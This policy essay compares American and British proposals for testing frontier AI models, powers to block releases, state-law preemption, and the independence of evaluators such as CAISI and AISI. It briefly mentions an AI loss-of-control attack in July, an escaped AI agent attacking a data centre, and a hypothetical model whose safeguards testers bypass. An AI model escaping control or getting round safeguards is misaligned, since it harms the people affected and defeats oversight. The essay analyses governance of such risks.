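The proposal with the most powerful sponsors has no published text. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, negotiated during the summer and early autumn with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks.

The bill would cover the most capable models and place a duty of care on their developers, who would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under negligence law, a duty of care requires someone who can foresee harm to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking such steps. The government could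 also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

This would put some of the burden of proof on the company without requiring permission for every model. It would also depend heavily on the commerce secretary, because companies would have to provide proof only if the secretary asked for it. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

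They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the talks more narrowly, as about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. That description may leave out a loss of control like the July attack.

Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", but President Trump saw no role for Congress, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) also partly attributed the lack of agreement to Trump's opposition. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. On 29 September, the day Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, *Bipartisan AI safety talks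 stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, then published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in early October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls it comprehensive. A framework lets a senator set out a full position without bargaining over every clause, and gives her party something to demand in later talks. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so Democrats cannot pass it without Republican votes.

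No American testing bill had become law by early December 2026. The Congress considering these bills ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress elected on 3 November.

### What the developers proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written proposals for a federal law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, assesses whether each provision of OpenAI's proposal would hold up. Under that proposal, an evaluator would examine models but could not block their deployment. The institute contrasts this with another framework that provides for blocking or reversing a deployment that fails.

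In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

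The critics have a good point about the standard of proof. The government would have to show both "imminent" and "catastrophic", and each is hard to show before a model is released, when nobody outside the company has used it. Unlicensed evaluators are also a weak check if a developer can choose a lenient one.

There is still a serious reason to involve a judge. After the export controls on Mythos and Fable, a developer might reasonably fear that officials with a broad power to block models would use it against companies they disliked. Judges could guard against this with a lower standard, such as whether officials had good evidence of a serious risk.

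### What would happen to state laws

The Obernolte-Trahan draft, the bill under negotiation in the Senate and Anthropic's draft would all override some state laws. Supporters of an override want developers to follow one national rule instead of several state ones. California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois requires an annual audit.

Companies this large, though, can meet two reporting deadlines with little added burden by following the shorter one. The stronger argument for a national law is that states lack much of the classified information and technical expertise that testing requires.

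Opponents worry that Congress would override state laws in exchange. State laws are the only American statutes that require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Congress replaced them with a duty of care that the commerce secretary never enforced, developers would have fewer binding duties than before. An override limited to the subjects that the federal law regulates would do much less damage than one covering all state laws on AI. Anthropic conceded that the wording of its proposed override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

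The Obernolte-Trahan draft's three-year limit on overriding state laws is a sensible compromise, since states could act again if the federal system failed. But an override that began in early 2027 would last into 2030 and remove New York's law just as it started to apply.

### Britain's promised bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech, which lists a government's plans for legislation, said ministers would seek to bring in such rules. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a planned bill would make the developers' voluntary commitments legally binding. He also planned to turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

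The bill never appeared. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it by at least a year to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Reports in September 2026 suggested that the plans had lapsed.

Ministers did not quite confirm this. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation earlier that month, and enclosed an article he had written for the Times. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

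Narayan compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. He argued from this that laws need expert institutions behind them. But the 1833 act also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has no such right, so the comparison supports giving it one.

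The government has better reasons for caution. Developers build most of the leading models abroad, and a British law that annoyed them might lead them to withdraw AISI's early access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that the institute keeps Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, and describes its position as delicate at a time of growing calls for regulation. However, the White House interrupted AISI's early access in September 2026 even though Britain had passed no such law.

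### Two committees and ten gaps

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report is mostly about harms that are already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition without consent and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee found that many regulators deal with parts of AI but none co-ordinates the others. It also complained that large developers can pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to spot a fault.

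Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a law that places responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain. This would protect people from harms that frontier testing misses. For example, a small, cheap model that cannot hack anything can still discriminate against job applicants. But a law this broad would cover thousands of businesses, and Britain's earlier AI bill stalled after ministers decided to broaden it. A short bill on frontier testing could pass sooner, and later legislation could cover the rest.

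Byrne's committee produced the more relevant report for frontier models in November. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), or HC 689, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. American legislators have tried to fill several of the same gaps:

| Gap the committee found in Britain | Closest American law or proposal |
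|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Legal power to obtain models | Hawley-Blumenthal and Schatz-Warner bills |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Illinois's law; Obernolte-Trahan draft |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | SB 53 frameworks, which must cover internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
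| Compulsory incident reports | SB 53; FRONTIER Act |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Senate talks; kill switch bill |
| Safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, if the model is large enough |
| Liability and redress | A House Democrat's October draft on lawsuits |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 |

The power to halt deployment is the largest change because it would let a public authority overrule a developer. The committee says voluntary co-operation does not currently guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". It argues that the government, answering to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. It wants a regulator separate from AISI so that the institute can keep its research role.

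That decision requires a definition of unacceptable risk, which is the first gap on the committee's list and perhaps the hardest to fill. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Without a definition, a regulator could stop almost anything or nothing. Parliament could start with a few dangers that are easier to measure, such as help with biological weapons, and let the regulator add others with Parliament's consent.

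The committee makes an economic case for legislating. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. This is plausible, but the estimates come from studies of productivity and do not measure the effect of regulation. An opponent could cite the same figure to argue that a slow regulator might reduce those gains.

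Foreign open models are a harder problem for the committee's approach. The committee reports that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their model weights. Parliament could forbid British businesses to use a particular open model, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading it. This is probably why the committee also wants an international convention, criminal penalties for misuse, a duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights. It says that none of these would be enough alone.

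Governments usually answer committee reports within two months, so a formal reply was not due until January 2027. The committee cannot introduce its recommendations as a government bill, and ministers can reject them.

### The Prime Minister's four principles

Burnham's statement on 30 November came less than two weeks after the committee's report and repeated some of its ideas. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be a force for good that stays out of the hands of bad actors.

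Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's presidency in 2027. For now, the principles require nothing of any developer, and the statement contains no commitment to a frontier AI bill. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which is much the same arrangement as before. He also created and chairs a cabinet committee on AI, which could settle the disagreements among ministers that had held up legislation.

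The same statement does include some compulsory rules, but for other businesses. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, essential services, data centres and some IT providers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped AI agent attacked a British data centre, the data centre would have a legal deadline for reporting the attack, but the developer that lost control of the agent would not have one under Burnham's principles.

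An international agreement is attractive to a country that hosts few frontier developers. If the United States and China accepted the same rules, a company could not escape them by releasing its model elsewhere. But both countries would have to agree, and Trump opposes regulation at home. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

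The AISI letter behind his statement was more alarming than the principles. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the institute's leaders as saying they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter does not settle whether Britain needs a law, but it makes relying on developers' own assurances harder to defend, because if no reliable evidence exists, developers don't have it either.

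### One borderline result under three proposals

The proposals that address how to stop a model or keep it off the market compare as follows:

| Proposal | Covered | Tests or checks | Who could stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department, before release | Release is illegal until the developer complies with testing | Not passed |
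| Kill switch bill | Over $100 million of computing and $500 million of revenue | Company keeps shutdown tools ready | Homeland Security secretary, in an emergency | Not passed |
| Senate talks | Most capable models | In dispute | Government, if it judges a model unsafe; company can go to court | No published text |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Unlicensed evaluators | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophic risk | Company promised revisions |
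| *Guardrails for growth* | Frontier AI | Independent verification | A public authority with a new power to halt deployment | Awaiting government reply |

The differences matter most when a test result is unclear. Suppose evaluators measure how often a new model can break into a practice company network, and decide in advance that a success rate above 30% is dangerous. A copy without safeguards succeeds in 7 of 20 runs, or 35%. The launch version refuses to help, but specialists get past its safeguards after 40 hours. The evaluators want to delay the release. The developer replies that few criminals would work that long and that its monitoring would catch those who did.

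More testing might not settle the argument. With a 35% success rate over only 20 runs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. If 200 runs gave the same result, the range would still be about 29% to 42%, which includes the 30% limit. Someone has to decide without knowing whether the model is over the limit, and each proposal gives that decision to a different person.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the model would stay off the market while the Energy Department finished its work. Officials could ask for more material about the safeguards, and the developer would have a strong reason to strengthen them. Once the developer had complied with every request, it could probably release the model despite the 35% result. It would know that a federal report described the weakness, which could be embarrassing in a later lawsuit.

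Under the terms reported from the Senate talks, the developer could launch unless the government intervened. To intervene, officials would have to judge the model unsafe and be ready to defend that judgment in court. American judges reviewing an agency's decision usually ask whether it had reasonable grounds, and a 35% success rate with safeguards that could be bypassed might well meet that standard. The outcome would therefore depend mainly on whether an official was willing to act against a large American company.

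Under Anthropic's draft, the model would almost certainly go on sale. To stop the sale, the government would have to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent, and a result just above the limit on a practice network is far too weak to show that.

A full approval regime would be stricter than any of the three, because the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough. Parliament could create one by filling the gap the committee left on safety evidence before release. With the same test result, the developer would probably fail to show this, and the model would stay off the market until its safeguards improved.

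The best rule depends on how the harm from a dangerous release compares with the harm from delay. Suppose one in five models with a result like this is dangerous, and a delay would let evaluators find out which one. Delaying all five prevents one dangerous release and holds up four harmless models. Waiting is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than four times as much harm as a needless delay.

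Supporters of approval think the harm could be thousands of times greater, so they would accept many needless delays. Opponents can answer that dangerous models may be much rarer than one in five, and that keeping such a model from defenders harms security. For an ordinary cyber risk like the one in this example, the opponents' case is fairly strong, and it may be enough to let officials block the model but require them to justify the decision to a court.

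That reasoning is weaker for the danger that worried AISI most, a rapid acceleration in AI development as AI systems build their successors. The institute warned that clear evidence of this "may only become available once it is already under way". If a court waited for proof that a catastrophe was imminent, it could be too late to prevent it.

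## Independence from ministers and from the enforcement role

Most of the British and American proposals depend on findings from a public evaluator. Anyone who controls that evaluator can soften a finding before a court or regulator sees it, and ministers may want to do so for political reasons. Developers may also share less with an evaluator that can punish them.

### Protection at four regulators

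The Bank of England sets interest rates and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The American FDA and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) license medicines. The law gives ministers much less control over the two financial bodies than over the two medical ones.

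| | Bank of England and PRA | FCA | FDA | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the head | Crown, on ministers' advice; one eight-year term for the governor | Treasury; five-year renewable term for the chief executive | President, with the Senate's consent | Health department |
| Dismissal | Only for long absence, bankruptcy, or being unable or unfit | Only for incapacity, serious misconduct or conflicting interests | President, at will | Civil-service rules |
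| Direction | No orders on interest rates; PRA must consider a Treasury letter on economic policy | Must consider a similar letter; Treasury can require a review of a rule | Health secretary can overrule decisions | Ministers hold the licensing power |
| Publication | Publishes its own reports | Publishes its own reports, but not firms' confidential information | Must publish its reviews of new drugs | Publishes summaries of its assessments |

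Legal protection from dismissal has limits. In 2015 the Chancellor, George Osborne, removed Martin Wheatley as chief executive of the FCA by declining to renew his contract. Osborne did not have to allege misconduct. The following year Parliament fixed the chief executive's term at five years, but a minister can still refuse a second term. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, another statutory regulator, and a former head of Amazon's British business replaced him on an interim basis. Ministers wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth.

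Marc Quintyn and Michael Taylor's 2002 paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) divides a financial supervisor's independence into four parts. Regulatory independence is the freedom to write technical rules. Supervisory independence is the freedom to inspect firms, license them and impose sanctions. Institutional independence covers the supervisor's legal status and how its leaders are appointed and dismissed. Budgetary independence covers its money.

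Quintyn and Taylor consider supervisory independence the hardest kind to guarantee, because supervisors do much of their work in private. A minister can telephone to suggest patience with a struggling bank and leave little trace. Quintyn and Taylor therefore recommend legal protection for staff whom a bank might sue, and clear rules about when a supervisor must act. AI testing is vulnerable in the same way, because ministers could leave an evaluator's report untouched but discourage it from running a test that would produce bad news.

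### Why financial regulators have more protection

Part of the explanation is historical. The Bank of England was a private company from 1694 until 1946, so it was used to running itself long before Parliament gave it control of interest rates. The FDA grew out of a chemistry bureau in the Department of Agriculture. British ministers took the power to license medicines because they thought someone answerable to Parliament should hold it.

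Economists also had a strong argument about timing. A government can win votes by cutting interest rates before an election or sparing a weak bank, while the inflation or bailout comes later, perhaps under another government. Quintyn and Taylor note that country experts blamed political interference for worsening almost all the large banking crises of the 1990s. The IMF and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, now expect supervisors to have operational independence. Medicines regulators face weaker international pressure to be independent.

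Politicians are tempted to interfere in drug decisions too, but less consistently in one direction. Patients' groups may want a drug approved quickly, while a scandal makes ministers want more caution. The FDA has also relied on its scientific reputation, which makes overruling it politically risky.

The timing of benefits and harms in frontier AI looks more like that in banking. A government that overlooks a bad test result immediately gets investment, tax revenue and friendly relations with a powerful company. If the model later causes serious damage, different ministers may be in office. This supports giving AI evaluators at least as much protection as bank supervisors have.

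### The emergency contraception decision

In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let a drug company sell Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription or age limit. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, had accepted her scientists' view that young women could use the drug safely without a doctor. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her to refuse. Sebelius argued that the company had not studied enough of the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some of whom are about 11.

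No health secretary had publicly overruled an FDA drug decision before. Hamburg published a statement the same day giving her own conclusion and the secretary's order, so the public could see who had made the decision. In 2013 federal judge Edward Korman called the refusal politically motivated and scientifically unjustified and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The administration gave up most of its resistance that June.

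Earlier interference with the same type of drug was harder to see because the FDA's own managers made the decision. In December 2003 outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let an older version be sold without a prescription, but the managers refused the application the following May. Outsiders learned that the refusal was unusual only after congressional investigators found that senior officials had been unusually involved.

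The Commons business committee wants the government to decide which AI risks society should accept, and a minister could reasonably overrule an expert after deciding that a model's benefits justify a known danger. But the minister should have to do so openly, with written reasons, and leave the evaluator's finding unchanged.

Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish a summary of its review of each new drug, including significant disagreements among its reviewers. An AI law could include the same safeguard, so that a director who softened a conclusion would also have to publish the staff's objections.

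### The Supreme Court's limit on independent agencies

Parliament can protect the leaders of a British evaluation body however it likes, but Congress has less freedom to protect the leaders of an American one because of how the Supreme Court interprets the president's constitutional powers.

In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress could forbid the president to dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The justices reasoned that the commission's work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the executive. Congress relied on that ruling when it created many later agencies.

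*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the audit board that Congress set up after Enron collapsed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's members only for good cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause as well. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue operating.

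On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by 6 to 3 that the president could dismiss FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* notes that Justice Thomas joined all but one part of the majority opinion.

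The Court did not fully define executive power, but its three examples were writing binding rules for private parties, judging cases inside an agency, and suing in the government's name. A body that could order a developer to delay a model would almost certainly be using executive power. So the for-cause rule that protects members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now looks unreliable, and Congress could not safely copy it for an AI regulator. President Trump had already dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

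On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow because it was based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

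### What Congress can still protect

*Slaughter* leaves more room for a body that tests models and reports than for one that gives orders. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. His examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, so this is encouraging for an evaluator but proves little. He also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

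The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. Congress could create a similar AI evaluator that could publish whatever it found and whose director the president could not dismiss. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give the power to carry out laws to an official it can remove, so this evaluator could not order a developer to do anything.

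A congressional evaluator would have difficulty getting access to models. A congressional committee could subpoena a developer's documents, but it would struggle to get a working model that way. The Commerce Department could instead order the developer to provide the model for the congressional evaluator to test, but the president's officials could then protect a favoured company by never giving the order.

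Congress could instead keep the evaluator inside a department and protect a less senior official from dismissal. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, from "inferior officers", who work under them. In earlier cases the Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers with limited duties. An evaluation director who was appointed by the Commerce Secretary and made no policy might qualify. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can still protect such officers, though its reasoning makes that protection harder to defend.

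Congress can also make interference slower or more visible without limiting dismissal. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorums (a minimum number of members who must take part in a decision) and votes that need more than a simple majority. But with a quorum rule, a dismissal can leave a body unable to make decisions. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which judges disputes between employers and unions. The five-seat board then had two members, one short of its quorum, for most of the year.

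The effect of such paralysis on AI would depend on whether developers need the board's approval to release a model. If they can release models unless the board objects, a president could prevent it from blocking any of them by leaving it without a quorum. If they need approval first, the same vacancies would keep every new model off the market, and developers would press the president to fill them.

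A better use of a special majority would be to protect findings. Suppose a board has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to change or withhold a report by its technical staff. Three members from the president's party could not suppress the report on their own. If the president dismissed the other two, the three would still be one vote short, and the report would go out as the staff wrote it.

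This rule would be safest for non-binding reports. In 2021 the Court held that a senior official appointed by the president must be able to review patent judges' decisions, and it might require the same for a staff finding that automatically stopped a release. The president could also appoint friendlier members, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

Requiring notice before a dismissal gives weaker protection. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without doing so. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

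### CAISI's place in the government

The proposed statutes for CAISI would make it harder to abolish but would do little to protect its findings. Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced S. 3952, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (US Senate, 2026). The bill would formally establish CAISI inside NIST. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that CAISI would develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry.

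An earlier version passed the same committee in 2024 with the support of more than 45 technology organisations, companies and advocates. That version would have established the AI Safety Institute (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*). The 2026 bill instead reflects what the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) calls the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding". If the 2024 bill had become law, the Commerce Secretary could not have abolished the institute or changed its statutory name on his own, though he could still have changed its priorities.

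The June draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also establish a centre by statute, to keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation. That purpose gives the centre a stake in American companies' success. An evaluator can help an industry by finding faults early, but it will face a conflict of interest if an honest report would put a Chinese competitor ahead.

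ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes moving the institute out of the Commerce Department and making it a regulatory agency. This would free it from the department's trade policy. Since *Slaughter*, though, the president could probably dismiss the agency's head at will, so it would still not be independent of the White House.

A testing law can also make an evaluator's independence depend on its staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's proposed federal law would let a developer launch if CAISI missed its deadline. An administration that disliked the tests could undermine them without changing any results, by leaving vacancies unfilled until CAISI could no longer finish on time.

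### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government was testing Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2 to 1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according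 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, but the president directs both. So Anthropic has reason to worry that what it tells CAISI about a model's weaknesses could reach government lawyers trying to prove that its products are unsafe. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a cautious company lawyer might still advise engineers to answer only what CAISI asked.

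The dispute also makes CAISI's findings harder to believe. Anthropic's supporters could suspect revenge if CAISI reported a serious fault in Claude, while the Pentagon's supporters could suspect that officials were protecting an American company from bad publicity if it reported nothing wrong. Findings about a rival on better terms with the president would raise the opposite suspicions. Independence therefore protects developers as well as the public, which may be the most persuasive argument for it in a Congress reluctant to regulate them.

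A testing law could deal with part of this by barring other agencies from using the evaluator's confidential material in procurement disputes. It would need an exception for urgent threats, such as stolen model weights, and someone outside the department should check how officials apply it.

### AISI's missing statute

AISI has waited for a statute since at least January 2025, when the government promised to put it on a statutory footing, partly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers still made changes to the institute after that, and Kyle (2025) announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025.

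That July an MP asked whether ministers would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In October the government gave a similar answer in the Lords when asked about binding regulatory functions for the Institute, and described the Institute's research.

The institute then changed departments in July 2026. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September ministers admitted that parts of its old department, unlike AISI, had not yet been assigned to a new one. By contrast, when ministers decided in March 2025 to merge the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA, they needed an act of Parliament to complete the merger. A statute would not make AISI permanent, but it would give MPs a chance to object.

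AISI is now unusually close to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office put a new AI Taskforce in the same part of government as AISI to drive the national AI strategy and promote growth. When Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts with the Prime Minister and AISI in September, the Cabinet Office made her both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Narayan, the AI minister, serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which tries to attract investment.

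Keeping the institute close to government has advantages. The AI Security Institute says it set itself up "like a startup in the government", combining official authority with a private company's speed. Burnham received the institute's November warning letter and read parts of it to MPs the next day. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that government institutes have national security information that developers lack. A body outside government can receive secret information too, but it needs formal agreements with the intelligence agencies, and ministers could threaten to end those agreements.

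The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should become an independent technical body with no regulatory powers. It warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body, had become less effective because it never got its planned independence. It suggested modelling AISI on the National Data Guardian, who has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance on how health services use patients' data, while a separate regulator enforces data protection law.

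The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes official economic forecasts, may be an even better model because its findings often embarrass the government that pays for it. The Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. The law gives the OBR complete discretion over how it does its work, provided it is objective, transparent and impartial.

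The OBR's rules also had a gap that an AI evaluator's rules should avoid. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast. It had offered to provide one, but under the rules at the time it could publish an official forecast only if he requested it. Markets reacted badly, and Parliament closed part of this gap in 2024. An AI evaluator with a right to publish should also have the right to begin a test, or ministers could prevent unfavourable findings by never commissioning one.

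An act for AISI could therefore give its director a fixed term and require a Commons committee's consent for appointment and dismissal. Ministers could set priorities in a published letter but could not order or cancel a particular test. AISI would publish its findings after removing trade secrets and details that would help attackers. If a minister wanted to withhold more on security grounds, the full version could go to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see classified material.

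### One body or two

Both sides of the debate about AISI's role want it to have a statutory basis, but they disagree about whether it should become a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks AISI's work depends on voluntary co-operation and access to talented people, and wants to protect both. Under the committee's plan, a separate regulator would have the power to halt a model. The Tony Blair Institute also thinks regulatory powers would threaten AISI's trusted position, though it accepts that Britain may eventually need a separate frontier AI regulator.

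ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* instead proposes making AISI itself the regulator. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, and companies would need another to build applications on a licensed model. A security board could order a shutdown. The regulator would also ban certain abilities outright, including improving or developing other AI systems.

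Experts are scarce, and a single body for testing and enforcement would need fewer of them. A regulator that cannot understand a test has to rely on the people who ran it, so separating the two roles may only add officials and delay. A single body would also find it harder to blame another if a dangerous model got through its checks.

But ControlAI's plan would give AISI a lot of routine work. It would require a licence for data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly the capacity of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a data centre would need more than three years to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations. Many universities and ordinary cloud companies have clusters of this size, so evaluators could spend much of their time processing licences for organisations that will never train a frontier model.

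The proposal also puts its "independent" regulator under the science and technology department, which the Prime Minister has since broken up. It presents the change as an existing government promise, but ministers had promised a statute to support AISI's voluntary work, not to make AISI a licensing authority.

In the United States, *Slaughter* adds a constitutional reason to put evaluation and enforcement in separate bodies. An evaluator that only tests and reports has some chance of keeping its leaders' legal protection against removal, but would probably lose it if Congress also gave the evaluator power to punish companies. In Britain, the choice between one body and two depends mostly on how enforcement affects what developers tell the evaluator.

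### Does enforcement end candour?

Aviation offers evidence that people withhold information from a body that can punish them. In 1975 the American aviation regulator, the FAA, started a programme for pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes. Many were reluctant to report them to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The programme has since collected more than two million reports.

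Accident investigation is also separate from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American crashes and makes recommendations, but the FAA decides whether to change the rules. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because it often has to criticise that department's regulators. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the transport department but separate from the Civil Aviation Authority. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

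The American board can issue subpoenas, and British investigators can require a witness to answer questions. The law also encourages honest answers by limiting how they can be used afterwards.

England's High Court ruled on the limits of that protection in 2016, after police asked for the investigators' material on a jet crash that killed 11 people during an air show at Shoreham in 2015. The court let the police have film from cameras on the aircraft but not the pilot's statements to investigators, because disclosing those might discourage witnesses in later cases from speaking freely.

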